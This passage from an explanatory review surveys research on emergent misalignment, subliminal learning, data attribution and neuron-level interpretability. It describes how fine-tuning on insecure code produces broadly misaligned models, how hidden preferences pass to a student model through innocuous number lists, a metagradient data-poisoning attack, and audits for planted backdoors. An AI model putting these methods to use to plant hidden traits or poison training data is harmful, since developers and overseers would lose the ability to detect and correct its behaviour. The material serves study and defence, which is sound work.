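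Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It too became misaligned in many of the fields tested. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that the broad behaviour is easy to bring out because the model already represents it.

### A villain among the features

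To look for such a representation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of those values. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o and obtained 2.1 million features. From these they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and tested each one by steering, which means changing the model's internal values h while it runs:

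h → h + c · v

The number c sets the strength and direction of the change. One feature with a particularly strong effect was most active, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less frequent. Subtraction almost completely removed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, but not the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on bad legal advice.

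These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, although strong steering also made some answers incoherent. The feature is only part of the cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies other features that become less active during fine-tuning, and strengthening some of them made the misaligned models behave better.

Gradient averaging is a plausible reason why training on bad code would strengthen a villainous persona. Details specific to each example push the weights in different directions, so their effects partly cancel. If one existing direction makes all the bad answers more likely, every example pushes the weights the same way along it. Strengthening that direction then lowers the loss quickly, and it affects every other prompt where the direction matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona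 Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that fine-tuning uses a representation of personas that the model already has. A model that writes bad code but is otherwise harmless would also fit the training data, so, as with the coin at the end of the level, the data don't determine whether the model learns the narrow solution or the broad one.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, as expected if the representation already existed. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

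### Size, layers and stopping early

Not every model reacts like GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, once on insecure code and once on secure code, and repeated this with a second seed. Each version then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the difference in average score between the insecure-code and secure-code versions, which excludes any harm from fine-tuning on code in general. The table shows the five models with a statistically significant effect for at least one seed. The layer counts come from the developers' published designs.

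| Model | Weights, in billions | Layers | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 61 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 61 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 94 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 80 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 48 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two models showed the effect with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion weights. With GPT-4o included, at an estimated 200 billion, the correlation between size and effect was 0.67. But the effect did not consistently increase with the number of layers. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the largest effect, though it has fewer layers than Qwen3-235B or Llama-3.1-70B. Two models of the same depth and size can also react quite differently. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same design but lacks the later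 training that turns a model into an assistant, showed only about half the effect. Because the models differ in data and training methods, these comparisons can't isolate the influence of depth.

The amount of training matters too. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before its other answers had become measurably worse. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid significant misalignment by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI does not give customers access to GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, so the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

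Early stopping worked less well when the training data resembled the test questions. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and no stopping point kept 90% of the skill without misalignment. This may partly explain why *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the phenomenon as robust across model families and sizes, while Schreiber and Goldstein found it in so few models. Measurement may also contribute, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

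The evidence on repairs is mixed as well. OpenAI brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% misaligned answers with 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an equally quick recovery in other models came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which three repair methods reduced misalignment, but it could still return in certain contexts, some of them harmless.

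### A preference hidden in numbers

With insecure code, a reader can at least see that the training examples are bad. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which the examples look meaningless. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
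2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In one version with a Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

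Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training the teacher changes its weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the Jacobian at the shared starting point, the table of rates at which the outputs on the unrelated prompts change with each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then change by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one gradient step to match them, with a squared loss, its weights change by

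Δ_S = η · Jᵀ J Δ_T

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two lists of changes entry by entry and add up the results:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · |J Δ_T|²

Because a square can't be negative, the student's step points partly along the teacher's change, unless that change has no effect on the outputs being matched. If the teacher acquired its preference through a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, or at worst leaves it unchanged to first order. The argument does not depend on the content of the prompts.

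Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, w_1 and w_2, both 0. The model's animal score is w_1 and its number score is w_1 + w_2. Training the teacher to raise its animal score to 1 changes only w_1, but this also raises its number score to 1. When the student learns to match that number score, both its weights move to 0.5, so its animal score rises to 0.5. If the student's animal score were w_1 − w_2 instead, the same training would still move both weights to 0.5, but its animal score would stay at 0.

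Different starting weights can create this kind of mismatch in networks with hidden layers. J depends on the weights only if a network has hidden layers, so two such networks from different seeds can connect numbers and animals in different ways. Layering helps explain why shared starting weights matter, but the effect needs only two layers.

The theorem covers a single small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee later steps will keep pointing in the teacher's direction. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a larger change in the teacher at first gives the student a clearer signal, but can later reduce the share of the change the student recovers.

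The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the wolf-loving teacher only received an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. As summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal values, and the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. The second paper also describes work by Schrodi and colleagues that traced the transfer to the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer.

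### Does the student need the same starting point?

In October 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that transfer does not require the teacher and student to share starting weights. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and in August *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had still argued that a shared start was required. Tang and colleagues trained students on number lists from teachers that shared some or none of the students' training history. The table gives the share of runs in which the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical size of the increase in those runs.

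| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

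The effect can occur when teacher and student don't share the same starting point, but in these tests it was far stronger when they were the same model. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also required long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

Part of the signal lay in how often each number occurred. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists by drawing each number independently, with the same frequency as at the start of the teacher's lists. These lists passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

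In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. But the probabilities included those of animal names, and the transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed these names from a version of the training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. This transfer is therefore easier to explain than transfer through number lists. Developers are also more likely to use this method, since they commonly train small models on a larger model's probabilities.

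### A fragile effect with several explanations

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depended heavily on the method of fine-tuning. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original table of weights W_0 fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

W = W_0 + (α/r) · B A

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its scale. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for wolves was weak at low ranks, peaked at rank 32 and almost disappeared at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, they found no transfer.

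The wording around the question mattered just as much. The student had trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which names the model. When the researchers tested it without this instruction, mentions of wolves at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with plain SGD. So neither low rank nor an optimizer like Adam is essential, though SGD needed a much higher learning rate. The two studies used different models and training settings, so both results can be correct. Together they suggest that one can't predict the strength of the effect from the data alone.

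A reward can also carry a hidden preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model with some trait scores a student model's answers. The student acquires the trait if the high-scoring answers also tend to be ones it would be more likely to give if it had more of the trait. The goblin reward worked similarly, but anyone who searched for the favoured words could see them.

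Subliminal learning doesn't require a large or very deep model. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses a kernel to analyse a simple version of the experiment, in which a network for handwritten digits has extra outputs that play no part in recognising them. The teacher is trained to recognise the digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and is trained only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, but it still gains some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

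Tang and colleagues varied the size of language models directly, but their Pythia models differ in width as well as in number of layers, and nobody has reported a version in which only the depth changes. In the experiments with next-token probabilities, the preference of the model with 160 million weights transferred to every larger model up to 2.8 billion, but little transferred from any of them to the smaller model.

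Nief and colleagues come closest to showing what individual layers do. They switched the student's fine-tuned changes on and off in different places and recovered most of the preference using only those in the first half of the layers, at the position of the word "Qwen" in the opening instruction. Copying the resulting internal values into an unmodified model produced the preference there too, but not when they were copied only at the last token before the answer. The early layers add the signal, and attention in later layers apparently has to carry it to the answer.

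## Tracing an unexpected output to its cause

OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's mentions of goblins by counting the word, but most unexpected outputs have no marker that easy to spot. To explain one, an investigator has to ask which training data caused it and which part of the network produced it. Investigators answered the first question for the goblins by auditing the reward, and partly answered the second for emergent misalignment by finding a villain feature in GPT-4o. Researchers have developed general methods for answering both.

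### The influence of one training example

The direct way to measure what a training example did is to remove it, train again and compare. This takes a whole training run per example, so researchers use an estimate called the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to machine learning in 2017. If a network trained on n examples, removing example z changes the loss on a test input by approximately

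(1/n) · ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) and ∇ℓ(test) are the gradients of the loss on the two examples, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. At the end of training, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. Without z they no longer do, so the weights move until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. Multiplying ∇ℓ(z) by H⁻¹ gives how far they move, which is farther in directions where the loss is flat than where it curves steeply. Taking the dot product of this movement with ∇ℓ(test) gives the change in loss on the test example.

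Suppose a model has a single weight θ and outputs θ for every input. It trains on 100 examples whose correct outputs average 3, with the loss ½(θ − y)², so θ ends at 3. An example with a correct output of 13 has a gradient of −10 there, and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the example will change θ by −10/100, to 2.9. Retraining without it gives the new average, 2.899. For a test input with a correct output of 4, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.1, and it actually rises by 0.106.

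The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that removing the example changes the weights only slightly. Deep networks violate the first two assumptions, because their loss has many minima and engineers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. H may not have an inverse, because some changes to the weights have no effect on the loss. In practice, researchers add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction (called damping) and approximate the rest of the calculation.

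Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how accurate the estimates are. For each network, they picked a test image with a high loss and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it. They removed each of the 40 in turn and trained the finished network a little further without it. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects, which is 1 if the estimates put the images in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

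| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 2,600 weights | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG, 13 layers | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Residual network, 18 layers | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Residual network, 50 layers | 0.22 | 0.36 |

On ImageNet, the correlations for a 50-layer network were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues attributed part of the decline to curvature. In small networks for which they could compute H exactly, the largest curvature rose with depth, and the estimated changes in the weights became less accurate. But the networks in the table also differ in size and design, and extra width lowered the correlation in the small networks too, from 0.82 to 0.56 in one widened from 8 to 50 units.

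The measured effects were themselves unreliable on ImageNet. Training the network for two more passes through all the data, without removing anything, changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. With 1.2 million training images, the effect of removing one can easily be too small to detect among changes of this size.

### What the estimates really measure

Two years later, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They divided the mismatch between an estimate and a full retraining into five parts:

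1. Retraining from the original starting weights can reach a different minimum from the one near the finished weights.
2. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the finished ones, but nothing does this in retraining.
3. Further training changes an unfinished network even if no example is missing.
4. The formula treats the network as a straight-line function of its weights.
5. The computer only approximates the multiplication by H⁻¹.

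The last two are errors in the estimate, and in most networks they were at least ten times smaller than the others. The first three arise because retraining and the formula describe different changes. Bae and colleagues therefore defined the change that the formula does describe, the proximal Bregman response. It is the set of weights θ that minimises

(average change in the training outputs) − (1/n) · ℓ(z) + ½ · λ · |θ − θ_s|²

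where θ_s is the finished network's weights. In words, one makes the finished network worse on example z while keeping its other answers and its weights close to what they were.

To compare the two, they removed 20 randomly chosen digit images, one at a time. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measured effects on the test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Further training from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
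|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG, 13 layers | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| Residual network, 20 layers | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Twenty removals give only a rough correlation, but the difference between the first and last columns is too consistent to be chance. The one-bit experiments described earlier suggest why the results in the first column are so poor. Removing an image changes the run much more than changing one bit of one weight does, so the retrained network may differ from the original in many ways that have little to do with that image.

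Bae and colleagues found no strong relation between depth and any of the five parts, contrary to Basu and colleagues' report. They tested fully connected networks on a small set of digits, so the result may not hold for 50-layer networks, but it weakens the case that depth is the main cause. The reinterpretation also made the method more useful, because someone looking for mislabelled examples doesn't need to know what a full retraining would produce. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a 2023 paper, adopts the same definition for language models. But influence defined this way doesn't show how the model would have turned out without certain data.

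### Differentiating through a whole training run

Newer methods answer that question by applying backpropagation to training itself. Each training example i gets a weight w_i that multiplies its loss, where 1 means normal training and 0 means removal. If the seed and all rounding are fixed, these weights determine the final network and therefore its loss f(w) on any chosen test input. The gradient of f with respect to w is called a metagradient.

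A training run is a chain of updates, much as a network is a chain of layers. Let s_t be everything that the next update depends on, which means the network's weights and, for Adam, the running averages. The backward pass starts with the rate at which the test loss changes with the final state and works back through the updates:

Δ_t = (∂s_(t+1)/∂s_t)ᵀ · Δ_(t+1)

At each update, the computer also calculates how each example in the batch affected the new state, multiplies that effect by Δ_(t+1), and adds the result to that example's total.

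The backward pass needs the states in reverse order, and storing every intermediate value would take terabytes even for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solved this with REPLAY, an algorithm that stores a few states and recovers the others by repeating parts of the training, as checkpointing does for the layers of a network. For a run of 10,000 updates, REPLAY can work with about 40 stored states and the computation of about five training runs.

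The algorithm computes the metagradient exactly, but for ordinary training the result was often infinite and generally useless. In the one-weight valley described earlier, each update multiplies a small disturbance by 1 − η · a. The backward pass multiplies by the same factors, so the metagradient can explode over many updates, just as ordinary gradients can explode over many layers. If the loss instead curves slightly downwards, so that the factor is 1.01, 2,000 updates enlarge the disturbance about 440 million times.

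A finite metagradient can also be misleading, because it gives the slope of f at the original data, whereas removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0. If f rises and falls many times in between, as it can when training is chaotic, the slope at weight 1 doesn't predict the value of f at weight 0.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for training methods that respond smoothly. They trained a network three times: once on the original images, once with the pixels of 1,000 training images shifted by a small random amount, and once with those pixels shifted by twice that amount. If training is smooth, the second shift should move the final weights in the same direction as the first. On CIFAR-10, three changes consistently made training smoother: widening the network, placing batch normalization before the nonlinear functions instead of after, and scaling down the final output. The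 smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. How chaotic training is therefore depends partly on the network's design, and the chaos can be reduced without making the network shallow.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a simpler remedy, which is to train normally for a few hundred updates and start the calculation from there. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that a disturbance matters much less once training is under way. But the method then can't measure the influence of the data used in those first updates.

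### How well the predictions hold

MAGIC uses the metagradient to predict the effect of removing any set of examples S. If g_i is the entry for example i, the predicted change in the test loss is

−(the sum of g_i over all examples in S)

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the resulting losses with the predicted ones. For a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, versus 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, on examples of instructions and answers, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also close in size to the true ones. The predictions became less accurate when more data was removed, because they extrapolate in a straight line from the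 original run.

Part of this success comes from fixing the seed. Earlier methods tried to predict the average over many seeds, and no method can predict from the data alone how one network will differ from that average. MAGIC instead predicts how one particular run would have gone. Predicting the average would require repeating the calculation for several seeds.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with ten seeds on CIFAR-10 and with a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned on short stories. The method's main drawback is that every test input needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. Because one pass can measure a weighted combination of several test inputs, Chen and colleagues were able to estimate the influences on 500 inputs from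 far fewer passes.

| Model and number of backward passes | Rank correlation, 1% removed | Rank correlation, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Image network, 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Image network, 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Language model, 500 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Language model, 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Language model, 50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The exact method works almost perfectly for the language model, perhaps because fine-tuning starts from a trained network and is usually more stable. The versions that need less computation lose about half of the accuracy or more. For the pre-training of a large model, even one exact backward pass would take several times the computation of a run that already lasts weeks. The tests also removed examples at random, whereas an investigator would usually want to remove a group of similar examples. The effects of similar examples would tend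 to add up instead of cancelling, which could move the network too far from the original run for the straight-line prediction to be accurate.

### Reading the parts of a network

The second question concerns the finished network. Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains ordinary hidden units, called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number a, its activation, from the running sum and then adds a · w to that sum, where w is a fixed list of numbers. Explaining a neuron means finding out what makes it active and what it adds.

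A circuit is a set of such parts and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. To trace one, a researcher picks an output and multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. The product estimates how much the output would change if the neuron were switched off. The researcher keeps the neurons with the largest values, repeats the process for the neurons that feed them, and checks the result by switching neurons off. The check is necessary because these estimates leave out interactions between neurons. Researchers can trace small networks completely, as they did with the one-layer network that adds numbers as angles.

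Many researchers trace learned features instead of neurons. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, replaces each part of the language model GPT-2 with transcoders, small networks that learn to reproduce a part's output using only a few active features at a time. Features are often easier to read than neurons, but the explanation describes a substitute that only approximates the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders do, so the substitute may be unnecessary.

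*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of a Llama model with eight billion weights. The neuron is active on questions about a password-cracking program and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These questions seem unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention what they have in common. In both cases the neuron adds "John", which is the name of the Gospel's author and the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper.

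The neuron's activation is negative in these cases, so it adds a negative multiple of w. Suppose that w lowers the score of "John" by 2 for each unit of activation, and that the activation is −1.5. The neuron then raises the score by 3, which makes "John" about 20 times as likely relative to every other token, if later layers don't alter this change. Someone who looked only at w, or only at the inputs, could therefore misjudge the neuron's effect.

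The neuron doesn't store either fact by itself. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons mostly represent related concepts. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This is encouraging for explaining deep models, because if meanings changed at every layer, an explanation would have to reinterpret the outputs each time.

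### Does a neuron have one meaning?

Until recently, most researchers thought individual neurons were too confusing to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Apparent mixtures often result from growth during training. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy",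 and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early deep image classifier, made sense. With the same model size and training data, changes of the kind that help deep layers learn made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If this is right, the late layers were hard to interpret because they had trained badly, not simply because they came late.

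The 90% figure is rough. Cammarata warns that it depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds more formal tests on another Qwen model. Given a written description of a neuron, a second language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

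Shone and Dunlap's figure seems even stronger, since a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But this is a different claim, because a neuron could have one job in a recipe and another in a legal text without ever doing both at once. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position and expects superposition in the running sum, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons.

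The strongest objection is the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning, nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts, though software might search it.

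Under the scaling law for MAI-Base-2, a 2.9% rise in loss is also about what one would expect from training with a third as much computation. Losing a rare behaviour can raise the loss by far less than that, so the neurons this test discards could include the ones responsible for an unexpected output.

Experiments that change a network's internal values also need care, because a direction can reliably cause a behaviour without having one fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt built the vector for this purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary features behave this way, but it is a reason to test any explanation at several strengths.

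### From explanation to forecast

Most of this work begins after a model has produced an unexpected output. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one original aim of interpretability research was to anticipate problems, including in models that do not exist yet. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives the need to anticipate problems as one reason for changing direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team needs to find the causes of unwanted behaviour and anticipate how training will shape future models.

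Some methods have already made correct predictions. MAGIC's forecasts were made before the retraining that confirmed them. Engstrom and colleagues went further and used metagradients to choose training data that would produce a desired result. By altering a small part of the CIFAR-10 training set, they lowered a network's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. They also selected fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, which then scored 42.5% on MMLU, compared with 41.2% when fine-tuned on all the data. *GUILD* (2026) uses the same calculation in robotics to decide which demonstrations to collect next.

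Forecasts from a network's internal parts are more limited. The neuron descriptions from Tigges and colleagues predict when a neuron will be active in new text, but not what the model will write. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues came closer to predicting outputs. They found that activations before fine-tuning helped predict which answers would become misaligned afterwards.

In all these tests, the researchers decided beforehand what to measure. Computing a metagradient requires choosing a test input, and Zhang and colleagues already knew that misalignment could occur. When an output is unexpected, as with ChatGPT's goblins, nobody has decided in advance what to measure.

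A search through the network can start from a less precise question. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and the researchers built methods that search the weights for such behaviours. A developer could run this kind of search between training and release. Every test model, though, had a backdoor, emergent misalignment or subliminally learned preferences that researchers had put there on purpose.
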